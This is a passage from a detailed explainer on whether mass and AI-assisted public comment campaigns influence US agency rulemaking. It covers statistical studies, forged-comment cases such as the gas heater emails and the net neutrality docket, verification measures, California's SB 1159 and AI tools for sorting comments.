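The first row seems to conflict with the published article, in which the EPA cites campaigns at lower rates. The two versions may define a citation differently, and they cover slightly different rules.

The gap in the second row mainly reflects how much each comment gave the EPA to answer. The agency usually mentions a form letter only once if it just praises or attacks a rule, according to Balla (2020), in *GSA's Mass and Fake Comments Meeting*. When a comment contains evidence, the agency discusses it again for each point. One campaign in favor of the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limit on carbon emissions from power plants, used a twelve-word text, while a consumer group's own comment on the plan ran to 16 pages.

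The third row is closer to a measure of influence. The researchers sorted both requests and changes into five kinds: who the rule covered, which substances it covered, what results it required, when it took effect, and what monitoring and reporting it required. But campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted fewer requirements or later deadlines. The 16-point gap could therefore mean that the EPA prefers detailed comments, that it gives more to companies, or that it finds a later deadline easier to grant than a tighter pollution limit. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2019), the earlier conference version, warned that its data could not provide definitive evidence of direct influence.

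### Form letters and lawyers on the same side

In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord objects to comparing how the EPA treats technical comments with how it treats form letters. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a long technical comment while its digital team collects form letters supporting it, and the comparison can't show whether the letters helped the lawyers.

Suppose a consumer group files a 60-page comment asking the agency to extend the space heater rule to garage heaters. The group also collects 50,000 form letters that say only "keep our families safe". The agency cites the long comment 14 times, mentions the form letters once and adds garage heaters to the rule. Someone comparing the two documents would credit the long comment with the change, since the form letters never mentioned garages. But the agency might have rejected the request if it hadn't known that 50,000 people supported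 the group.

Judge-Lord also argues that counting each organisation's campaign separately exaggerates the amount of evidence. The 1,049 campaigns average about 48 per rule, but he finds that an EPA rule rarely has more than two or three coalitions campaigning on it. If 40 environmental groups send similar letters about one rule, they all win or lose together.

His own study compares coalitions that ran campaigns with coalitions that didn't:

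1. He drew a random sample of 31 rules that had both a campaign and a final version. He then added 45 rules on which the same organisations had commented without a campaign. The rules came from 36 agencies.
2. Software removed any text copied from the proposal, then looked for ten-word phrases that a comment shared with at least 99 others. Judge-Lord traced these form letters to the organisations behind them and grouped the organisations into coalitions.
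3. Research assistants read what each organisation had asked for and compared it with the change between the draft and the final rule. They gave a score of 2 if the agency had done most of what the organisation wanted and −2 if the rule had moved decidedly the other way.
4. A regression on 228 coalitions, some of them single organisations, estimated how a campaign related to the score. It adjusted for the coalition's size, whether it supported the proposal, which agency wrote the rule and who was president.

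Judge-Lord distinguishes private-interest coalitions, which businesses usually lead, from public-interest coalitions, which nonprofits usually lead. Let $P$ equal 1 for a public-interest coalition and 0 for a private-interest one. The estimated difference in score between coalitions with and without a campaign is

$$0.448 - 1.490 \times P$$

With a mass comment campaign, a private-interest coalition's estimated success score is 0.448 higher, while a public-interest coalition's is 1.042 lower ($0.448 - 1.490 = -1.042$). That loss is about a quarter of the distance between total failure and total success. The table gives each group's estimated score relative to private-interest coalitions without a campaign.

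| Coalition | No campaign | Campaign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interest | 0 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Public interest | +0.39 | −0.65 | −1.04 |

The private-interest estimate is too uncertain to be very useful. Its standard error is 0.341, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, and only 11 private-interest coalitions in the coded data ran a campaign. The loss for public-interest coalitions is harder to attribute to chance. Judge-Lord doesn't give a standard error for that estimate of −1.04. If the estimates for the two kinds of coalition are roughly independent, the standard error would be about 0.38 and the 95% interval would run from −1.8 to −0.3.

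Larger campaigns did not clearly do better. In one version of the regression, a coalition's estimated score falls until it has collected about 415,000 comments, then rises, and exceeds the score for having no campaign only above 830,000. Judge-Lord suggests that officials learn something meaningful about what the public wants only from a very large campaign. But very few campaigns are that large, so one or two unusual cases could have produced the upturn. In the earlier EPA data that the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes, half of the campaigns had 408 comments or fewer, and only two of 1,244 had more than 500,000.

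Payday lenders ran one of the largest campaigns in Judge-Lord's data, collecting over a million comments against a rule proposed under Obama. They got the rule weakened somewhat but did not stop it.

### Do campaigns backfire?

The −1.04 is unlikely to be the effect of campaigning. If it were, environmental groups would do much better if they never asked their supporters to write. But an agency that doesn't care about form letters can ignore them, and has no obvious reason to punish the group that sent them.

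A more likely explanation is that public-interest groups campaign when their position is weak. Suppose a group averages a score of +1 on rules it is well placed to win and −1 on rules it is likely to lose, whether or not it campaigns. It works on ten rules without campaigning, seven of them winnable, and averages +0.4. It campaigns on another ten, only two of them winnable, and averages −0.6. Campaigning appears to lower its score by a full point, although it had no effect. If every campaign had raised the score by 0.3, campaigning would still appear to lower it by 0.7.

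Judge-Lord's adjustments remove some of this problem. For example, the regression adjusts for whether a coalition supports or opposes the proposal, since supporters score about 1.5 points higher. But it can't adjust for how firmly officials had made up their minds about a particular rule, which a group's lobbyists may know before the group decides to campaign.

The problem works in the other direction for businesses. If they campaign only when they expect to succeed, their apparent gain of 0.45 could come entirely from choosing cases they were likely to win anyway. Judge-Lord also suggests that a business campaign may surprise officials more, because officials already expect environmental groups to have popular support.

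In a second analysis, Judge-Lord compared each organisation's results on rules where its coalition campaigned with its results on rules where its coalition didn't. The estimate for public-interest campaigns hardly changed:

$$-0.022 - 1.170 = -1.192$$

So the poor results aren't simply due to weak organisations running most of the campaigns, though an organisation may still save its campaigns for the rules it finds hardest to influence. In another version of the analysis, Judge-Lord also compared coalitions lobbying on the same rule and got −1.25. But adjusting for how the average organisation did on that rule doesn't help much, because a rule that is hopeless for environmental groups may be easy for industry to win.

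The comparison within organisations is also less precise than its 3,870 observations make it look, because the organisations in a coalition largely share one result, and the biggest coalition had 217 members. Judge-Lord's standard errors account for the same organisation appearing several times, but not for coalition members winning or losing together.

Judge-Lord attributes the negative result to campaigns that lost under President Trump. The relevant coefficients sum to −1.42 for public-interest campaigns under Trump and −0.75 under Obama. The Obama figure is less certain, but it suggests that hostile officials are only part of the explanation.

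Comment campaigns are probably more likely to succeed when officials already agree with them. *How Do Advocacy Campaigns Affect Policy?* (Alderman and Judge-Lord, 2025), a student research project, looked at comments on the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) rule about breaches of health data. Advocacy groups including Planned Parenthood won changes to the definition of a health record. The researchers think Democratic administrations may be more receptive to such requests. If so, the campaign may have won because officials already favored what it asked for.

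### Influence by way of Congress

An agency that ignores 50,000 form letters may still care if those letters prompt a committee chair to write to it, because Congress controls the agency's budget, can call its leaders to hearings and can overturn its rules.

Judge-Lord describes how this may have worked for the national Do Not Call list, which lets people block telemarketing calls. FTC officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to stop the rule. But when the agency published its proposal, it received thousands of supportive comments, which groups such as the Consumer Federation of America had encouraged. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" the members the industry was counting on. Congress passed a law the next year confirming the agency's authority. The officials saw the opposition fade, but they couldn't know how much the comments had contributed, because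 telemarketing calls were already unpopular and members could have noticed that without a campaign.

To test this route more generally, Judge-Lord studied 147 coalitions of more than one organisation and counted the members of Congress who commented for or against each coalition's position on a rule. Campaigns would help through Congress if they led more members to support the coalition or fewer to oppose it, and if that then improved the coalition's results.

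| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Campaign and supporting members, private-interest coalitions | 2.2 times as many |
| Campaign and supporting members, public-interest coalitions | 1.2 times as many |
| Campaign and opposing members, private-interest coalitions | 26% fewer (could easily be chance) |
| Campaign and opposing members, public-interest coalitions | 14% more (not clearly different from the private-interest figure) |
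| Each supporting member and the coalition's score | +0.008 points |

There is some evidence that campaigns draw in members of Congress, at least for business-led coalitions, although a prominent rule may attract both without one causing the other. There is almost no evidence that those members then raise the coalition's score. The best estimate is 0.008 points per member, with a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.05. At that estimate, even 18 members, the most that any coalition had, would add only 0.14 points. At the top of the interval, they would add almost a full point, so the data don't rule out a useful effect. But in the comparison within organisations, all three estimates for members of Congress are slightly below zero.

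The regression results don't support either of Judge-Lord's own summaries. In the chapter's abstract, he writes that coalitions are more successful when they mobilise more members of Congress. In the dissertation's *Conclusion*, he calls the number of allies in Congress "the only clear predictor" of success that a coalition can control.

The abstract's claim that legislators side disproportionately with business-led coalitions is also hard to reconcile with the results. After the adjustments, public-interest coalitions without a campaign had the support of about twice as many legislators as private-interest ones. The abstract may describe an earlier version of the analysis. Judge-Lord completed the dissertation containing both chapters, *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, in 2021 and does not seem to have published a later version that resolves the conflict.

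His data could also miss some requests from members of Congress. Their comments usually appear in the docket, but a member who wants to keep a request private can contact the secretary's office instead. The most powerful members may not need to make their demands in a comment at all, which would fit Kinnard's finding that the SEC gave their comments no special weight.

A comment campaign that draws in Congress can also help its opponents. When the Treasury proposed rules against online gambling under a 2006 law, unusual public attention brought in two bipartisan groups of legislators. One group raised concerns about how the Treasury was running the rulemaking, while the other urged it to go ahead despite interest-group opposition.

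### Nearly a million comments on clean water

In 2014, the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed the Waters of the United States rule, which defined the streams, wetlands and other waters that the Clean Water Act protects. A coalition of 15 environmental organisations collected 943,931 comments in support. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) also filed a 69-page technical comment for itself and several other groups, including the Sierra Club. These groups wanted the agencies to keep the proposed protection for tributaries and adjacent waters, strengthen three other parts of the rule and finish the rule quickly.

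The 2015 final rule gave the coalition some of what it wanted. The agencies kept the protection for tributaries and adjacent waters and added some protection for other waters, such as prairie potholes (shallow wetlands left by glaciers) and vernal pools (which fill only in certain seasons). They did not narrow the exemptions for ditches and waste treatment systems. Judge-Lord scored the result as 1, or "some desired changes".

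The agencies had already proposed to protect tributaries, so the campaign could only have helped there by stopping the agencies from giving way to farmers and developers. It could have helped win the extra protection for prairie potholes, but so could the 69 pages of technical argument or the agencies' own staff. The campaign didn't get what it wanted on ditches, despite sending nearly a million comments.

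Judge-Lord compares this with a rule on fine-particle air pollution that attracted only 163 comments. A coalition of three organisations led by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, wanted the EPA to end a policy that let companies measure larger particles instead. The coalition ran no campaign and also scored 1. The EPA ended the policy but let states delay the change, a delay Earthjustice had opposed. The comparison shows that environmental groups could sometimes get as much without a campaign, but two rules aren't enough to establish what campaigns do in general.

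The water campaign was also odd because some of the public pressure came from the president's own side. Organizing for Action, which had grown out of Obama's election campaign, collected 69,369 of the comments to help the administration do something it already wanted to do.

Officials used the comments to defend the rule in public. EPA administrator Gina McCarthy told Congress that 87.1% of them were supportive, and the agencies wrote in the preamble that the final rule reflected over a million comments, most of them in favor. Potter calls this political cover. In 2011, an EPA official defended a clean air rule the same way, telling a Republican-led House committee about more than 800,000 supportive comments, around two-thirds of which came from campaigns. The comments may have made it easier for the agency's leaders to stand by the rule, but citing them doesn't show that they changed it.

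The political cover ended when the administration changed, and that change affected the rule far more than the number of comments on each side did. Opponents had run 47 campaigns of their own, including the American Farm Bureau Federation's "Ditch the Rule", and collected more than 27,000 comments, about one for every 35 from the environmental coalition. When President Trump ordered the agencies to begin repealing the rule, he cited opposition from farmers, ranchers and agricultural workers. The EPA adopted a narrower definition in 2020, while acknowledging in the preamble that "a significant number of comments" had favored the 2015 version.

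### Effects outside the text of the rule

Commenters often ask for more time to comment, or for the agency to speed up or delay a rule. When an organisation asked for changes to both timing and substance, Judge-Lord's coders gave priority to substance, so his scores may miss some successes on timing. If a campaign wins two extra months for comment on the heater rule, and the agency then can't finish before an election, the next administration may drop the rule.

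There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. A 2008 study by Shapiro examined whether rules with more comments took longer to finish, but it had only nine cases. Members of Congress do try to slow rules down. Lowande and Potter, cited by Kinnard, found that members sent the EPA 1,517 comments on proposed rules between 2007 and 2017, including 178 that asked for procedural changes. Members who strongly disagreed with a proposal were more likely to make such requests.

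Like Fan and Yao, Judge-Lord left out proposals that never became final. Suppose opponents campaign against ten proposals, and the agency withdraws three and finalises the other seven unchanged. A researcher who looks only at final rules will record seven failures and no successes, although opponents got what they wanted three times out of ten. A researcher who included the withdrawals would still have to find out whether the campaigns caused them.

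In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Downing and colleagues report that support from any one of four groups of commenters, considered alone, predicts whether the SEC adopts a proposal. When they include all four groups together, support from retail investors is no longer a significant predictor. They interpret this as a sign that retail investors may be better able to block SEC rules than to push new ones through. This is weak evidence of a veto, because retail investors could also have no influence and happen to agree with groups that do.

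Campaigns can also change how an agency explains a rule. Judge-Lord (2022), in *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 agencies. When groups raised concerns about environmental justice, meaning how a policy's benefits and harms fall on different communities, agencies more often changed the final document to address them. He reports in his dissertation that agencies were more likely to do so when more people raised such concerns. This is some of the best evidence that the number of commenters matters. But his measure includes changes to the preamble, where an agency can add a discussion of poor neighborhoods without changing any pollution limits. If the draft already discussed environmental justice, rules with more comments were less likely to change, perhaps because the agencies had anticipated the pressure.

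More participation might also help a rule survive in court. *How Public Participation Shapes Policy Outcomes in the Supreme Court* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes a project in which Judge-Lord links Supreme Court cases since 1980 to the comments on the original policies. The preliminary findings suggest that policies may do better when a wider range of people and groups took part. But policies that attract broad interest may also differ in other ways that matter to judges, which could explain the result.

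A campaign can benefit the organisation that runs it even if the rule doesn't change. Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that just 100 advocacy organisations had mobilised over 80% of all public comments. Most of them lobby repeatedly, so the supporters they recruit in one fight can write, donate or protest in the next. An organisation's enthusiasm for campaigns is therefore not evidence that they change rules.

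The number of comments alone can't stop a determined agency. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments, millions of them fake or computer-generated, on its proposal to repeal the net neutrality rule, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. That was far more than any agency had received on a rule before, but the commission went ahead with the repeal.

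Campaigns against interim final rules have even less opportunity to influence the decision, because the agency has already made it. The 108,000 comments on the White House environmental council's 2025 withdrawal of its regulations, for example, could at most persuade the council to reverse itself.

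## What happens when comments are faked or written by AI?

Faked comments can make a campaign look much larger than it is, and AI has made them harder to spot. It is less clear whether faked comments change decisions. The best-known recent case is a 2025 vote in Southern California, where an air quality board rejected limits on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails. Three people later said they knew nothing about emails sent in their names. But a gas company, officials from dozens of cities and a federal prosecutor also opposed the limits, and nobody has shown that the emails changed the outcome.

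### AI drafting, varied wording and forged names

"Fake" and "AI-written" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The table separates three practices, using the space heater rule as an example.

| Practice | Example | Did the named person agree? | What an official may get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person drafts with AI | A tenant has a chatbot turn her notes about the broken boiler into a letter | Yes | How much effort she made |
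| A sponsor varies the wording | A trade association recruits 10,000 people and uses software to word each comment differently | Yes | Whether the senders wrote independently |
| Someone forges the sender | A contractor files comments in the names of people who never agreed | No | Whether the named people hold the view at all |

Astroturfing means presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public opinion, for example by varying the wording of comments to hide the sponsor's role. Anyone with a list of names can forge comments without AI by attaching the same form letter to each name. A comment written by AI may accurately express what its sender thinks.

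The harm from a faked or AI-written comment depends on how officials use it. An agency can check a claim that only two laboratories can certify tip-over switches, no matter who sent it. A false name matters much more when officials count comments or rely on the sender's own experience, as with a wheelchair user's account of an inaccessible building.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the rules would have required zero-emission models to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas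 appliance, depending on the type and on whether they had met the target. The district expected the rules to prevent 2,490 premature deaths. In June 2025, its board rejected the rules 7–5, then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options.

Most items on the board's agenda get only a few comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times revealed that they came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the story. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

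CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. That would be about one email for every 25 people contacted.

District staff became suspicious of the emails. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several others appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. A shared address doesn't prove forgery, since a platform may send messages for people who have agreed to it, so the staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed sending a letter and three said they didn't know of one.

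We can infer very little about the other emails from these replies. If the five people were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of forged emails would be about 15% to 95%. But the sample probably wasn't random, because people who find a forged letter in their name may be more likely to reply, or may dismiss the district's message as spam. Without assumptions about the 167 people who didn't reply, the forged share among the 172 could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Some of those who denied writing may have forgotten clicking on a campaign page. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, the district would need about 100 replies. At the same response rate, it would have to contact around 3,300 people.

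It is also unclear whether CiviClick used AI. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company did not use it in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. The company also denies sending any email without consent. The district did not conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI, although politicians and journalists often cite it as an example of AI-generated comments.

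### Did the emails change the vote?

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink went further, saying in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". But consultants have a reason to exaggerate what their campaigns achieve.

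The emails could plausibly have had an effect because the board is more like a legislature than a federal agency. It has 13 voting members, some elected and some appointed. Those who spoke at the meeting included two county supervisors, a mayor and a city council member, who all answer to voters. There was roughly one email for every 850 residents, a higher rate than the one call per 3,000 residents in Michigan's smallest treatment group. But the heater rules were highly controversial, while Michigan's bullying bill attracted little organised opposition.

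The board was also under pressure from several other directions:

- **The gas utility.** A coalition that included SoCalGas persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against them.
- **The federal government.** Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. In 2023, a federal appeals court had already struck down a ban on gas in new buildings in Berkeley.
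- **Cost.** Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor who voted no, said the rules would punish ordinary people by making appliances more expensive. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents raised the same concern.

South Coast AQMD's published list of comment letters includes letters from cities, chambers of commerce, heater manufacturers and SoCalGas. It groups many of the other letters into batches, which total 856 letters against the rules and 24 in favor. So the list evidently leaves out most of the 20,000 emails. Even without them, the board would have seen lopsided opposition, though some of the 856 letters may have come from the same campaign.

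Five members voted yes, and a majority of the full board is seven, so the emails changed the outcome only if at least two more members would have voted yes without them. The best evidence would be a record of how members planned to vote before the emails arrived. The district's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

A similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area has the same gap in the evidence. The region's air district was considering when to enforce its rule phasing out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, an advocacy group, had paid a software company that uses AI for at least 85 of the letters the district received, according to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments filed in their names. In spring 2026, the district's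 staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the council claimed victory. The staff had noted local opposition, but that doesn't show that the letters changed their recommendation.

### Forgery before AI

The 2017 comments on repealing the net neutrality rule included far more forgeries. In 2021, the New York attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry had funded a campaign for repeal and paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, but the firms fabricated most of the supporters' consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A sponsor can therefore pay for forged comments without knowing it, especially if it pays per comment.

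A college student who wanted to keep the rule also used a script to file about seven million comments, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University. Repetition made both efforts easy to detect. Only 6% of all the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total.

The Federal Communications Commission proposed the repeal before any of the comments arrived, and Governing reports that 98.5% of the genuine comments favored keeping the rule. The commission repealed it anyway, so it probably would have done the same without the fake comments.

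A 2026 case in New Mexico shows how difficult forged comments can be to identify even when they share the same text. Residents complained that their names had appeared on comments supporting Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI that needs an air quality permit. The state's attorney general began investigating the developer in July, as Lopez (2026), in *New Mexico DOJ investigates alleged fake public comments on Project Jupiter*, reports. In October, his office published an analysis of all 17,419 comments, which Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, describes:

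| Comments | Position | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–10,600 | The same form letter in support | About 9,000 internet addresses, most sending one comment each |
| About 4,700 | Mostly opposed | 17 internet addresses |
| 22 in the names of officials, local governments and organisations | Not stated | One computer |

Several of the officials said they had not written or authorized the comments in their names. The two larger groups are harder to interpret. Most of the supportive letters listed out-of-state phone numbers, which is suspicious, but they came from separate internet addresses, which would also be true of a genuine campaign. The 4,700 comments could be forgeries, or volunteers might have typed in comments they had collected on paper. The attorney general wrote that his letter did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment.

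He asked the state's environment department to set the flagged comments aside and to consider reopening the comment period if it can't verify them. Excluding both large groups would leave only about 2,100 to 2,700 comments. The smaller count could matter legally, because he also asked for a ruling on whether the flagged comments should count in deciding if there is "significant public interest" in the permit.

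### Can officials recognise AI-written mail?

Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators respond differently to emails written by AI. In 2020, they had students write left-wing and right-wing advocacy letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. They then used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to generate similar letters. They emailed 32,398 letters, some by students and some by GPT-3, to roughly 7,200 state legislators.

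Overall reply rates differed by only two percentage points. Legislators replied at almost identical rates on gun control and health care. They replied slightly more often to the AI emails on education, though that difference could easily be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four points lower for the AI emails.

The experiment measured whether legislative offices replied to emails, not how legislators voted. Offices often send stock replies, so a reply doesn't show that the email persuaded anybody or even that anybody read it closely. Nobody asked the offices to identify the fake emails, so Governing's summary that they couldn't tell which were fake goes too far. The experiment also didn't compare real constituents with fake ones. The few students who wrote the human-written emails can't have been constituents of thousands of legislators across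 the country, so those emails misrepresented their senders too.

Some of the GPT-3 emails contained mistakes that revealed they were written by AI. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Kreps and Kriner advised offices to look for such mistakes and for missing details about the district. That advice is less useful now because current models make far fewer such errors and can add local details to every email.

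Detection software is a poor way to screen out AI-written comments. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy rates close to 90%. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 comments on a docket, and a detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will flag 900 of the AI-written comments and 900 of the 9,000 that people wrote, so half of the flagged comments will be from human writers. Many of the AI-written comments may also come from people who hold the views in them, and an agency would have no good reason to discard those.

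### Checking who sent a comment

Federal agencies don't have to verify commenters' identities, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to use software to group identical comments and, where feasible, to flag computer-generated ones. It also advised letting people ask an agency to remove or anonymize a comment that someone else filed in their name, though this helps only people who discover the forgery. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require agencies to check that every electronic comment comes from a human.

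Such a check would have stopped the student's script in 2017, but not a contractor whose human staff type in other people's names. Emailing each sender a confirmation link would show that someone controls the address, though a forger could create new addresses. Requiring government identification would stop most forgery, but it would also discourage comments from people who worry about leaks or retaliation.

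Agencies have started with milder measures. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal in August 2026, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). The South Coast district is considering human verification for all comments. A planning consultant told Planning Magazine that asking for a ZIP code would burden residents less. But purchased mailing lists include ZIP codes, so faked comments could include them too.

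California has also tried to ban some of these practices. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the two air district campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation of the South Coast emails had begun by mid-March. The legislature then passed SB 1159 by final votes of 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it in September.

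The law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a person submitted information to a government agency, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they send no more than an ordinary person might. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), the legislature added both provisions after civil liberties groups objected that an earlier version would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud.

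The law has large gaps. It doesn't cover forgery without AI, so if CiviClick's account is true, the law would not have applied to the campaign that inspired it, even if someone had forged every name. It also probably permits a sponsor to vary the wording of comments if the senders have agreed. Agencies may use the detection tools that California requires AI developers to provide, but public comments are mostly text, and the committee's analysis describes those tools as covering audio, images and video.

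### Letting AI sort the comments

Agencies can also change how they read comments so that repetition matters less. One practical reason to do so is that large dockets take a long time to process. Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the EPA took three years to revise its standard for fine particle pollution and had to deal with 700,000 comments in the process.

The older method groups comments that share phrases, as Judge-Lord's software did. It works well on form letters but fails when AI rewords them. For example, "These rules will raise costs for working families" and "Working families will pay more under these rules" make the same point but share no three-word phrase.

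A language model can group comments by the points they make instead. If 10,000 differently worded comments say that the heater rule is too expensive, the agency has one point to answer. The sponsor gains nothing by varying the text, at least if the agency responds to arguments rather than counting comments.

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. They tested their own system for matching comments with agencies' replies on the net neutrality docket, where the commission had cited individual comments by number. The system found 88% of the matches known from those citations.

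An 88% success rate would be good enough for common complaints but risky for unusual ones. If a tool misses 12% of comments at random, it has a 12% chance of missing a point that only one person raised. If three people raised the point separately, the tool would miss all three comments less than 0.2% of the time. Yet an unusual comment may be the one that threatens the rule in court, as in *Ohio v. EPA*, where the dissenting justices said only one comment had raised the decisive objection.

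Accuracy may also vary between agencies. Spangher and colleagues used a smaller model to find likely matches and a larger one to check them. The smaller model scored 0.73 or more at four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, but below 0.1 at six others, including the FDA, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches. Those six had at most 25 true matches each in the test, so their scores are very uncertain. About 29% of all comments never reached the analysis in usable form, partly because the software couldn't read some PDFs. An agency that relied on such a tool could overlook the long technical letters that it most needs to answer.

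Some evidence suggests that language models favor certain commenters. Spangher and colleagues had language models suggest changes to proposed rules, then compared the suggestions with real comments. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points that people had raised. Most models' suggestions agreed most often with government commenters, in one case with 68% of their claims, and least often with labor unions, with a low of 26%. Telling a model to adopt a persona didn't remove the skew. The study tested how models write feedback, not how they sort comments, so it is only indirect evidence that an AI summary would underrepresent unions. An agency could test that directly by having a model summarise comments whose contents its staff already know.

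The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that agencies need safeguards against such errors and biases before they rely on automated summaries. Caputo proposes that agencies document each AI system's purpose, testing and updates in the rulemaking record, and that courts defer more to agencies that have audited their systems. Without these records, a commenter would struggle to prove that the software had missed their point.

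### What remains of the personal letter

Personal letters took effort to write, which made them a sign of how much their senders cared. AI removes most of that effort, so officials can no longer infer much from unusual wording alone, and it may not even show that the sender exists.

Specific facts are still useful if an official can check them. Spangher and colleagues found that AI-written comments were more general than people's and contained fewer citations and personal experiences. But a person can give a chatbot those details, and a forger can ask it to invent them. A nurse's story about her hospital is therefore more persuasive if it includes her phone number or figures that an aide can confirm with the hospital.

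Forged comments also harm people who write honestly, because officials who can't tell real comments from fake ones may discount them all. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that more AI comments would make all comments less credible, and that safeguards against them would discourage people from taking part. Both effects would favor anyone who can meet officials in person, including lobbyists. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings, which are harder to flood with fake messages.

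Officials can also check whether a message is real by replying to it. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails that appeared to come from constituents who supported a gas pipeline, and learned that the people named had never sent them.

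## Do elected enforcement officials respond to the public?

Studies have found that elected judges and prosecutors often act differently when they are about to face voters, and that states that elect their utility regulators have had lower electricity prices. But these studies measure the effect of elections, not of letters. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether letters or complaints change what a state attorney general does. Complaints probably matter more than letters of opinion, because they can supply evidence for a case. Companies under investigation also lobby attorneys general, and there is much clearer evidence that this lobbying has changed decisions.

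### What an attorney general can do

Attorneys general get most of their power over companies from state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. *Consumer Protection* (Stempson 2018), a chapter in their national association's handbook, describes the usual tools. Most attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they sue, and many can make a company hand over documents or answer questions under oath. They can settle without suing in exchange for the company's promise to change its behavior. Courts typically treat a broken promise as evidence that the company broke the law. Attorneys general can also sue for refunds, payments to the state and a court order to stop the practice.

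Attorneys general also supervise charities, making sure that a charity's assets keep serving its purpose. This power gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in OpenAI's restructuring.

No office can pursue every violation. Stempson writes that a state's consumer protection staff can range from two people to 45. The chapter lists factors an office may weigh when setting priorities, including how many consumers a practice affects, how badly it hurts them, whether they are vulnerable, how the case would affect state law and whether it would bring useful publicity. Staff also have to consider what the attorney general personally thinks is important.

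The public takes part in this process mainly through consumer complaints. Kelley Drye's *AGs Celebrate Consumer Protection Week 2025* (2025), a law firm's advice to businesses, explains that complaints often start an investigation and that staff look at them first once an investigation is open. A petition or a letter of opinion is less useful to an investigator. The table compares two ways the public might respond if a company advertised a space heater with a tip-over switch that doesn't work.

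| What the office wants to know | Petition with 10,000 signatures | Complaints from 40 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did the company harm? | Unknown, since signers may not own the heater | At least 40, and probably many more |
| How badly? | Unknown | Burns, fire damage and money lost |
| Can the office prove deception? | No | Perhaps, using receipts, photos and witnesses |
| Would the public notice a case? | Yes | Only if the stories reach the news |

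The petition is better evidence that suing would be popular, which an elected official may care about, but the office can't build a case on it.

Unlike a federal agency making a rule, an elected enforcement official's office usually keeps no public docket and has no general duty to explain why it didn't act against a company. Courts rarely order it to sue. Most decisions not to investigate never become public, so researchers can't easily count how often complaints fail to prompt an investigation.

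### Do elected regulators side with consumers?

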